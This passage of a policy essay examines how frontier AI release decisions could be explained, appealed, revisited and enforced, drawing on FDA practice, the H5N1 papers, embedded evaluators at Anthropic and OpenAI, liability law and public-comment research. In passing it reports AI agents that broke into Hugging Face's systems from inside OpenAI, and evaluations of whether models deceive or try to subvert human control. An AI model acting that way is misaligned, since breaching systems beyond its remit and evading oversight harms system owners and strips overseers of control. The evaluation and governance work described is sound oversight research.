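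Suppose the Commission had received the Amazon report on 12 June. It could still have acted that evening if it thought the danger was urgent, but it would have had to give Anthropic written grounds and then hear the argument that weaker models could do the same things. The deal that ended the restriction could have become a formal decision instead of a set of promises that officials and the company each described in their own words.

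These rights belong mainly to the developer. The Act does not give a hospital that relied on the model the same right to a hearing, and it does not generally require the Commission to publish its grounds for a restriction. European procedure would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaint about the letter, but only part of the public's complaint.

### How the US drug regulator explains its decisions

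The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides whether private companies may release products that could hurt people, and it shows far more of its reasoning. To sell a new drug, a company must apply and submit trial results showing that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use.

For some difficult applications, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The committee usually meets in public, and the agency posts briefing papers beforehand. At the meeting, company scientists and FDA reviewers present their evidence, and members of the public can speak. The experts often vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

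When the agency approves a new kind of drug, it must publish its reviews. These include a summary of the conclusions, which must describe disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. The agency does not publish companies' trade secrets.

When the FDA rejects a drug application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong with it. For decades the public usually learned only what the company chose to reveal. FDA researchers found in 2015 that companies' announcements had left out about 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters about drugs that it had later approved. In September it added 89 about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly. Much like patients before 2025, outsiders who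 wanted to know why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had only the company's account of the failed tests.

An open process can still produce a bad decision. In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of its eleven members voted against treating the more favourable of two large trials as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the next June on the different ground that it reduced a protein in the brain, and three committee members resigned. But doctors and insurers could read the committee's objections and the dissenting review by the FDA's statisticians. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer later stopped selling the drug.

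The committee could not block the approval, but other institutions used the published evidence to limit its effects. A clinic's patients would find this harder with an AI model, because they can't protect themselves by declining to use it.

Agencies can also cut back on public meetings. In 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre suggested that committee meetings on individual drugs were no longer needed, partly because the agency was now publishing its refusal letters. That seems mistaken, because the meetings let people object before the FDA decides, and a letter explaining the decision afterwards can't replace that.

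### What a drug-style process for AI would need

The first requirement is a law. The FDA can demand evidence because companies may not sell a new drug without its approval. Under the June order, developers choose whether to take part, so if a reviewer publishes harsh findings, the next developer may decline. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. Such a law would have to specify which models need a review, what the agency may order, how quickly it must decide, and who can appeal.

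The agency would also need to define what it is approving. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Reviewers could instead assess a model against a list of named risks for a particular form of access. They might approve the flaw-finding model for 40 hospital software maintainers and refuse general release until its safeguards improve. Evidence could more easily support or refute this narrower judgement than a finding that the model is "safe".

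Timing is a serious problem. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, by which time a frontier model may be obsolete. The 30-day period in the June order is closer to what developers could accept but leaves little time for testing, a public meeting and a written decision. The agency could set the tests and acceptable limits in advance at open meetings, as a yearly citizens' panel would, and then apply them to each model within 30 days. The same exceptions would apply for new kinds of risk and for published weights.

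Part of any meeting about a dangerous model would have to be closed. The FDA already closes parts of its meetings to protect trade secrets. An AI agency could discuss a working way around a model's safeguards in private and still report publicly that testers had found one, how serious they thought it was, and whether the developer had fixed it. Someone outside the agency would have to check what it withheld, because officials could otherwise use secrecy to hide embarrassing mistakes.

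The process should also begin before general release. A drug company generally needs the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people, so the agency is involved years before the drug goes on sale. The AI equivalents of these tests are extensive internal use and trusted access. Reviewers who saw a model only when its developer wanted to sell it would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems from inside OpenAI.

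Finally, the agency would need staff who can test frontier models themselves and money that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies. The drug regulator is an imperfect guide, because companies' fees pay for a large share of its reviews. A new AI agency would also have to recruit from the few organisations whose models it judges. Publishing the reasons for each decision, including the reviewers' disagreements, would make it easier to notice if the agency became too close to those organisations, but would not prevent it.

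## Hearing challenges, revising decisions and enforcing the process

Publishing the reasons for a release lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but the decision won't change unless someone has the power to reopen it. Daniels and Sabin's conditions on appeals and regulation address this problem. A company can publish a system card by itself, but appeals need a judge outside the company to be convincing.

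### What an appeal needs

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model has given it to 40 organisations that maintain hospital software. Three parties object, and each needs a different kind of appeal. The developer refused access to a volunteer who maintains a records program that 300 clinics use, because the project has no security staff. A patients' group thinks that sharing the model with 40 organisations is already too dangerous. An employee who reviewed the launch thinks the developer left a failed test out of its case for release.

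| | Refused volunteer | Patients' group | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Any applicant the developer turned down | Any group that can describe how the model could hurt the people it speaks for | Any employee or contractor |
| Grounds | The developer misapplied its criteria or accepted a similar applicant | The case ignored a risk, a group of people or a safer option | The case omitted evidence or broke the safety framework |
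| Before whom | A senior employee who did not make the first decision | Three outsiders with fixed terms | A committee of the board, with a route to the regulator |
| Deadline for an answer | 10 working days | 14 days, and before launch for published weights | 5 working days, and before launch |
| Power | Grant access, with conditions | Narrow or suspend hosted access, or block publication of weights | Postpone the launch until the committee answers in writing |

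The volunteer's appeal is the simplest, and resembles a heart patient's request to an insurer for an exception. If the published criterion requires partners to maintain software that hospitals rely on, the volunteer meets it. The volunteer's lack of security staff may justify conditions, such as using the model only on the developer's own computers. But the developer has to say which criterion an applicant failed, because an applicant can't contest a reply like "we are unable to offer you access at this time" that gives no reason.

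The patients' group can't point to a victim yet, so it should only have to describe a plausible route to harm that the developer's case doesn't address. For example, if clinics take six months to install repairs, attackers can use each repair the partners publish to find weaknesses in clinics that haven't installed it yet. Competitors could abuse this rule to delay a launch, so the panel should dismiss complaints about lost sales and hear each argument only once.

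An employee who objects to a launch probably knows the most and has the most to lose. Nobody who approved the launch should hear the employee's appeal. The deadline for answering the objection matters because a company can defeat it by launching before anyone answers. The committee hearing the appeal may still reject the objection, but its members would have to sign the rejection.

### Why published weights need an earlier hearing

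A developer can hear most challenges to a hosted release after the launch, because it can still withdraw access, but it has to hear challenges to a release of weights before publishing them. Suppose a mistaken release does 1 unit of harm a day for as long as attackers can use the model, a release brings 0.5 units of benefit a day, and a panel takes 14 days to decide. Waiting for the panel's decision before launching then loses 7 units of benefit.

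| If the hearing comes after the launch | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| How long a mistake does harm | 14 days | 2 years, until the model is obsolete |
| Total harm from a mistake | 14 | 730 |
| Expected harm if 1 release in 20 is a mistake | 0.7 | 36.5 |

For the weights, waiting saves far more than the 7 units it loses, and it would be worthwhile even if only 1 release in 100 were a mistake. Waiting would be worthwhile for the hosted model only if more than half of releases were mistakes.

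The figure for hosted models assumes that harm builds up steadily. If attackers could collect hundreds of unknown flaws on the first day and save them, suspending access on day 14 would achieve little, and the hearing should come before release, as it should when weights are published. If a developer gave a month's notice before publishing weights, challengers would have two weeks to object and the panel would have two weeks to rule.

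### Triggers that reopen a decision

Appeals depend on somebody noticing a problem and complaining, but a developer can also commit in advance to reopen its decision if specified events occur. When the hypothetical model went to its 40 partners, it broke into 30 of 100 practice networks and its safeguards stopped 97 per cent of misuse attempts. Its developer might set the following triggers.

| Event | Trigger | Response |
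|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken | They stop fewer than 95% of attempts in a weekly test | Suspend the flaw-finding features within 24 hours |
| Someone misuses the model | One confirmed attack on a hospital, or three on anyone else | Block the account at once and review the whole decision within 72 hours |
| The model proves more capable | Outside testers break into more than 45 of the 100 networks | Repeat the risk assessment within 14 days |
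| Repairs fall behind | Maintainers have fixed fewer than half of the reported flaws after 90 days | Add no more partners |
| Safeguards improve | They stop at least 99% of attempts for eight weeks running | Consider general release |
| A rival publishes similar weights | That model breaks into at least 25 of the networks | Decide within 30 days whether the restriction still protects anyone |

The last two triggers could widen access. The developer needs them because restricting access also does harm, for example to the clinics whose software the volunteer can't check.

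If the weekly test consists of 100 attempts, safeguards that still stop 97 per cent of attempts will score below the threshold by chance in about 8 per cent of weeks, or roughly four times a year, and staff will learn to ignore the alarm. With 1,000 attempts, false alarms should occur less than once in 1,000 weeks, and the test would still detect a real fall to 93 per cent about 99 per cent of the time.

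In 2026, OpenAI revised its judgement of whether its Astra model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It had judged that the model might reach that level, and after more tests it concluded that the model did and needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. This is evidence that a company will sometimes revise a judgement even when the new one is inconvenient. However, OpenAI chose and interpreted the evidence itself, so this was not an appeal.

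### The bird flu papers as a model of revision

The 2011–12 dispute over ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu is a better example of revision, because an outside board reconsidered its own published advice before anyone did something irreversible. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin ran the experiments. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people.

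In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked both teams to leave out the details of their methods. It had no power to enforce this, but the journals delayed publishing the papers. In January the board published its reasons, mainly that a pandemic could be catastrophic and that the details would help someone start one. Peter Palese, a virologist in New York, objected that withholding them would slow down research that could save lives. Flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment, at first for 60 days. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay.

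The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. Fouchier's new version made it clearer that ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, so the virus seemed less deadly than early reports had suggested. Members also heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and the plan for restricted sharing had failed. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had insisted that he obtain an export licence.

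Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board and had funded both studies, rejected the criticism. Whoever was right, a funder with an interest in the result should not have organised the hearing. An AI developer that picks the witnesses for its own appeals would invite the same complaint.

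Even so, the board's process had several features that release decisions usually lack. The board gave reasons both times, so outsiders could see which facts had changed, and the split vote showed that the second decision was close. The reconsideration took about 14 weeks, which would be slow for a hosted model but seems reasonable for weights that nobody can recall after release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

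AI companies have no comparable board, and outside evaluators are the closest equivalent. The most active is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the challenge seems to have improved the reasons without changing the decision.

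METR's formal position was weak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions. The terms changed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions within preset categories and decides what falls within them.

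That power mattered within weeks. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

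The access also led to a finding unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed with narrower arrangements, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

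| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert human control | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar conduct |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in preset categories | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using conversations with staff | Redactions of non-public information, and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
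| What it may reveal about the limits | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as essential to the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

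Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce takes no payment for the work, though OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. But if OpenAI kept using a model it had withheld from the public, as it might with GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could report its findings to the committee but could not disclose anything to the public.

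*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that also give developers time to fix problems before the assessors' findings are published. The delay is sensible when assessors find a way around the safeguards that attackers could copy. It is harder to defend when they find that the company misjudged a release, because people need to know that while the model is on sale.

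Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think these terms fall well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee would have to reveal any doubts about a launch to the company first. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

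*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* lists five requirements for evaluators besides access: a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence and sufficient staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its November reviews are fairly good evidence that it will still publish unwelcome findings. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a government that can punish the bank. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, which might help.

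In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. An appeals panel would face the same difficulty. It could judge a claim that the safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts, but would struggle to judge a claim that the model is "well aligned".

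### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

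The researchers gave a different account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

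Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an evaluator's presence doesn't entitle every employee to hand over every file. But the effect on other employees may be the same either way, since those who don't know what the rules allow will probably tell METR less than they could. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting an independent person read the disputed messages and report whether they broke the policy.

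### What can compel a developer to follow its own process

An evaluator can embarrass a developer, but only the law can punish it. The main legal tools in the United States cover different failures.

| | Missing document | False statement | Bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
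| Federal consumer protection law | No | Yes, if it misleads consumers | Possibly, if it is "unfair" to consumers |
| Negligence lawsuits | No | Not by itself | Yes, if it was careless and caused harm |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | No; it punishes retaliation |

California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a breach of the developer's own framework, though a vague framework is hard to breach. The fines are also small enough that a company expecting to lose $5 million in sales for each week of delay would save money by launching and paying the fine. Protect Democracy could sue federal agencies for their records, but SB 53 gives outsiders such as the patients' group no similar right against a company.

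The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without any new AI law. CBS News reported that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). These demands are part of an inquiry and do not establish that anyone broke the law.

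The FTC would have its clearest case if a company made a false statement, such as telling customers that safeguards stop 99 per cent of attacks when its tests show 90. To challenge a bad release decision itself, the agency would have to show that the decision caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. For a first offence, the agency can usually order a company to change its conduct but not fine it. As under SB 53, saying little is legally safer, so enforcement may discourage developers from publishing their reasons.

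Negligence law comes closest to judging the decision itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts ask what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a tugboat was at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though this was common practice, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. By the same reasoning, if waiting a month would cost a developer $5 million but avoid a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million, launching anyway looks careless even if every rival would have done it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal weight because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

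A negligence claim generally has to wait until someone suffers harm, and the victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused it, which is hard for people who don't know that a model was involved. If attackers caused the harm, the developer will also blame them. Nuclear operators stay liable for harm that others cause if the operators' own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be similarly responsible. The nuclear comparison also shows the limits of compensation, because American law caps what the industry must pay after an accident, and the damage could far exceed that cap.

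Kierans and colleagues expect good records to reduce a careful company's liability. That is plausible if the developer answered its reviewers' objections, but if it ignored them, the records would be evidence against it. Its lawyers might then advise staff not to write their objections down. A rule requiring the company to record dissent would prevent this.

Whistleblower protection supports challenges, revisions and enforcement by bringing out evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers reports to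 the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list private evaluators, so an employee who took a concern only to METR would apparently need protection from another source. Developers could fill this gap by promising in employment contracts not to punish staff for what they tell a named evaluator in good faith.

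## Whether publishing reasons gives the public a say

Few of the people exposed to a release will file an appeal, talk to an evaluator or sue. At best, most will read the developer's reasons or a news story about them. If reading those reasons gives people some influence over what the developer does, a company that explains itself well may not need panels or comment periods. Otherwise, even an excellent system card gives these readers no say in the decision.

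### How published reasons can influence a decision

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model puts it on general release and explains that it expects clinics to install the most important repairs within a month. Others can then respond to that explanation without the developer inviting them or choosing their questions. A journalist can ask clinics whether the estimate is accurate, a hospital chain can cancel its contract, a legislator can call a hearing, and the victim of a later attack can cite the estimate in a negligence claim.

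Publishing reasons can also bring out facts that a panel would miss. Suppose one adult in 10,000 knows from their job that small clinics take six months to install repairs. A panel of 150 people drawn at random has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including anyone who knows this. If 50,000 people read the published reasons, and they are as likely as other adults to know it, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of them does. This helps only if such a reader speaks up and someone at the company listens.

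Some people who worry about AI risk would rather developers inform the public than ask it to authorize releases. They want people to know what the models can do, how employees can raise concerns, how a company decides whether a model is safe, and what it concluded. They expect existing institutions to prevent the largest mistakes once this information is public. Another worry is that a company that answers to everybody may drop reasons that are hard to explain and say less each time somebody misreads it. On this view, public criticism from a few well-informed people would do more good than consent from millions of half-informed people.

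Having to publish reasons can affect a decision before anyone reads them. An executive who would have to publish "we launched in October because a rival launched in September" may decide to wait.

Drug trials show what outsiders can do with information. Jasanoff (2006), in *Transparency in Public Science*, describes five trials in which GlaxoSmithKline tested the antidepressant Paxil on children and young adults. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had not disclosed that the drug did no better than a placebo in at least four of them. The company paid $2.5 million to settle and agreed to publish its negative results. After cases like this one, the editors of a dozen leading medical journals said they would not publish a company's trial unless it had been publicly registered from the start.

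Patients had no vote at GlaxoSmithKline, but they benefited from the information because it reached people who already had power. The attorney general could sue for fraud, and the editors controlled publication, which drug companies badly wanted.

### Why readers may still have no say

By launch day the company has already decided, so readers can influence the decision only if the company anticipated their reaction. A company will mostly anticipate reactions that could hurt it, such as those of large customers, investors and regulators. Patients of a rural clinic, by contrast, buy nothing from the company, and if they live abroad, they can't vote for the legislators who regulate it.

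Many readers also can't use the information they are given. After the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster, a US law made industrial plants report their toxic emissions so that people nearby would know what they were exposed to. Jasanoff notes that ordinary citizens could not interpret the figures until specialist organisations explained them. She argues that disclosure may be little better than concealment unless it reaches people who can criticise what they read. These people need not be scientists. A woman with silicone breast implants may be a better judge of their health effects than a behavioural geneticist, and a clinic's computer technician may see a problem in a release plan that AI researchers miss.

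Disclosure can also give most of the influence to those who need it least, such as the company that sells a regulated product. A law passed in 2000 let outsiders challenge the quality of information that US federal agencies publish. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found that atrazine, a profitable weedkiller, disrupted frogs' hormones. The manufacturer, Syngenta, turned to a private firm to sponsor more studies. One scientist the firm hired confirmed the harm, but the contract blocked publication. Studies that found otherwise became the basis for a petition against the EPA under the 2000 law, and the agency eventually chose to keep monitoring atrazine instead of restricting it further.

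A company may also explain a decision simply to make people accept it. De Fine Licht and Esaiasson's *Theorizing the Role of Justifications in Creating Public Acceptance of Hard Decisions* starts from the problem that elected leaders need most citizens to accept, or at least tolerate, their decisions. Seeking acceptance is reasonable for a government that voters can remove, but it is more troubling for a company, which the public cannot vote out.

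In *Beyond Transparency*, Williams-Jones argues that explaining a decision to people, even honestly, does not make them feel included in it. When institutions invite feedback, they often offer only "an opportunity to react rather than to influence outcomes". He wants institutions to show where public views entered the process and how they weighed competing interests. He also thinks distrust can be reasonable, so institutions should not treat it as a fault in their messaging.

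Asking the public for its views doesn't necessarily give it a say. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme looked a lot like market research. It objects that the programme was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's release decisions.

Even if OpenAI's later survey changed its rules for how models behave, that would not show that the public had a say, because market research changes products too. Any firm might make its chatbot less chatty to keep customers who find it annoying. A better way to distinguish public participation from market research is to ask whether the company would follow the public's answer if doing so cost it money. A question about delaying a launch by three months would test this, but a survey about a chatbot's conversational style rarely does.

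### Experiments on openness and acceptance

People can feel that a decision was legitimate without having had any influence on it. Researchers have mostly measured the feeling, which is easier to study.

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, gave people short fictional stories about representatives making decisions in a school, and varied how open the process was. People were more willing to accept the process if they learned the reasoning behind the decision, even if they learned it from a careful explanation after a closed meeting. Opening the meeting worked better than such an explanation only when the debate was respectful and rational.

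A developer could take this as advice to keep its launch meeting closed and have a good writer explain the decision afterward. Readers of the stories became more accepting of the decision even though their opinions could not have affected it.

Openness may help less when decisions trade off human life or well-being, as De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*. GovLoop's *Does Transparency Lead to Legitimacy and Trust?* describes the experiment behind this argument, which had more than 1,000 participants. A developer that writes "we think the early repairs are worth a 1 in 200 chance of a serious attack on a hospital" may repel even readers who would have made the same choice, but that would be a bad reason to leave the sentence out.

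*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) compared the effect of the procedure with the effect of people getting the result they wanted. The researchers ran 28 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In 19 of them, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to either give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers recorded what each person wanted, varied how the decision was made, then asked how fair the process had been and how willing the person was to accept the result.

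The table shows five of the experiments. An effect of 1 would be a shift from completely unwilling to completely willing to accept the decision.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A referendum instead of a decision by officials, on religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Discussion before experts decided about the money | 118 students | 0.015, not significant | 0.177 |
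| Discussion before a class vote about the money | 96 students | 0.014, not significant | 0.364 |
| A neutral vote instead of a rigged one | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| A referendum instead of a council decision, on a ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.024, not significant | 0.416 |

The last experiment used a random sample of Swedish adults and an issue then prominent in national politics. Getting the preferred result moved people's answers by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale, and letting citizens decide moved them by about 0.14. In 26 of the other 27 experiments, the result mattered more than twice as much as the procedure. The exception was the rigged vote, where people did notice that the researchers had cheated by making the class vote again in favour of the side that had lost.

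The second row most closely resembles the case of a company that consults people before its experts decide. Students who could discuss the choice beforehand rated the process as fairer, by 0.166, but were hardly more willing to accept the decision. With only 118 students, the true effect on acceptance could be as large as about 0.1.

In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got the result they wanted thought the procedure was fairer. So if a developer reports that 80 per cent of its users found a consultation fair, that figure may mostly reflect how many of them liked the launch.

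These were single decisions about fairly small matters, and none involved a company. Esaiasson and colleagues also acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust over many years. The two sets of results are compatible because De Fine Licht and colleagues asked whether people accepted the process, while the table shows effects on acceptance of the decision itself.

Neither measure shows whether the public had a say. A well-written blog post may satisfy nearly everyone who reads it without giving them any power over the decision, and a panel that does give the public real power may anger millions of customers by blocking a popular model.

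### What public comments change in American rules

US rulemaking is better evidence about public influence, because federal agencies must respond to significant comments on the rules they propose. Levin's essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* describes this duty as part of the gloss that courts and agencies have added to a sparse statute. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) recounts bold claims made for this process, including that it makes an agency's rules democratic.

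*When Will They Listen?* examines rules with large economic effects and reports that agencies made changes in response to 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies acted on more than half of the requests to clarify wording, but on a significantly lower share of the requests to change policy. A developer could therefore reach 42 per cent while giving commenters very little say over its decision. For example, if 60 comments on its launch plan asked for clearer wording and 40 asked for a different plan, it could accept 36 of the wording requests and 6 of the requests for a different plan.

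Businesses seem to get more of what they ask for than other commenters do. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and other commenters did not. Business influence grew with the share of comments that came from businesses.

*Inequality in Administrative Democracy* analyses more than 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and identifies over 6,000 organisations that lobbied on them. It finds that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful when they did. Rossi and Stack (2023) report that many rules attract no comments from individual citizens or from groups that represent the public.

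This doesn't prove that companies control the agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* concludes from financial rules that taking part does not by itself bring representation, but it also notes that a regulator may side with one group for good reasons. For example, a bank may know more than its customers about what a rule will cost. Similarly, a developer that gives more weight to a software company's comments than to a patient's may be responding to better evidence, though the patient would still have had less influence.

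### What mass campaigns achieve

Groups without much money often try to influence a rule by writing a short comment and asking thousands of supporters to send it. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, compared 1,049 such campaigns on 22 EPA rules proposed from 2012 with 417 comments that companies and organisations had written themselves.

| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
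|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned in its replies | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of requests that matched the final rule | 26% | 42% |

The EPA nearly always acknowledged a campaign but dealt with it briefly. It mentioned one electricity company's wastewater comment 154 times. In 54 per cent of all the comments, none of the requests matched the final rule.

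A match does not show influence, since the agency might have made the same change anyway, and Balla and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also could not fully separate the effect of a campaign's form from the effect of who organised it, because businesses facing regulation wrote 81 per cent of the organisations' comments, while groups that generally wanted stricter rules ran 68 per cent of the campaigns. In one of their three statistical models, the gap between 26 and 42 per cent was no longer significant.

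Large numbers of comments can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the public's influence. The head of the EPA told the Senate in 2015 that the agency had received over a million comments on a rule about protecting waterways, and that 87.1 per cent supported it. The final rule was in line with that majority, but the EPA had favoured the rule before anyone commented. By contrast, the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2014 to let internet providers sell faster access, then changed its plan in line with most of the comments after a large public campaign.

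The Center for Progressive Reform defends form letters by arguing that wealthy companies also pay professionals to draft their comments, and that a borrowed text can still express the sender's own view. This seems right, and it supports counting the letters as evidence of what people want, but an agency will rarely learn anything new from a 200-word letter.

Campaigns may have the most influence over which topics officials feel they have to discuss. According to *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, though those members tend to side with business-led coalitions. The *Conclusion* to the same work reports that agencies are much more likely to address questions of fairness when commenters raise them, and more likely still when many people do. If 5,000 patients wrote to the developer about rural clinics,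 it might add a section on them to its system card without changing the launch date.

Groups could also comment together. Research by the political scientist Maraam Dwidar, reported by the Niskanen Center, found that agencies are especially responsive to coalitions of diverse organisations. A joint comment from patients, nurses and volunteer software maintainers would probably have more influence than three separate ones.

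Even a good comment may come too late to change a decision. Murphy (2014) argues that agencies make most of their choices before they publish a proposal, and that the comment process exists almost entirely to build a record for the courts. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, by Susan Webb Yackee, examines the private conversations before that point, when lobbyists can try to shape a proposal or keep it off the agenda. A developer's large customers may likewise see a launch plan months before the public does.

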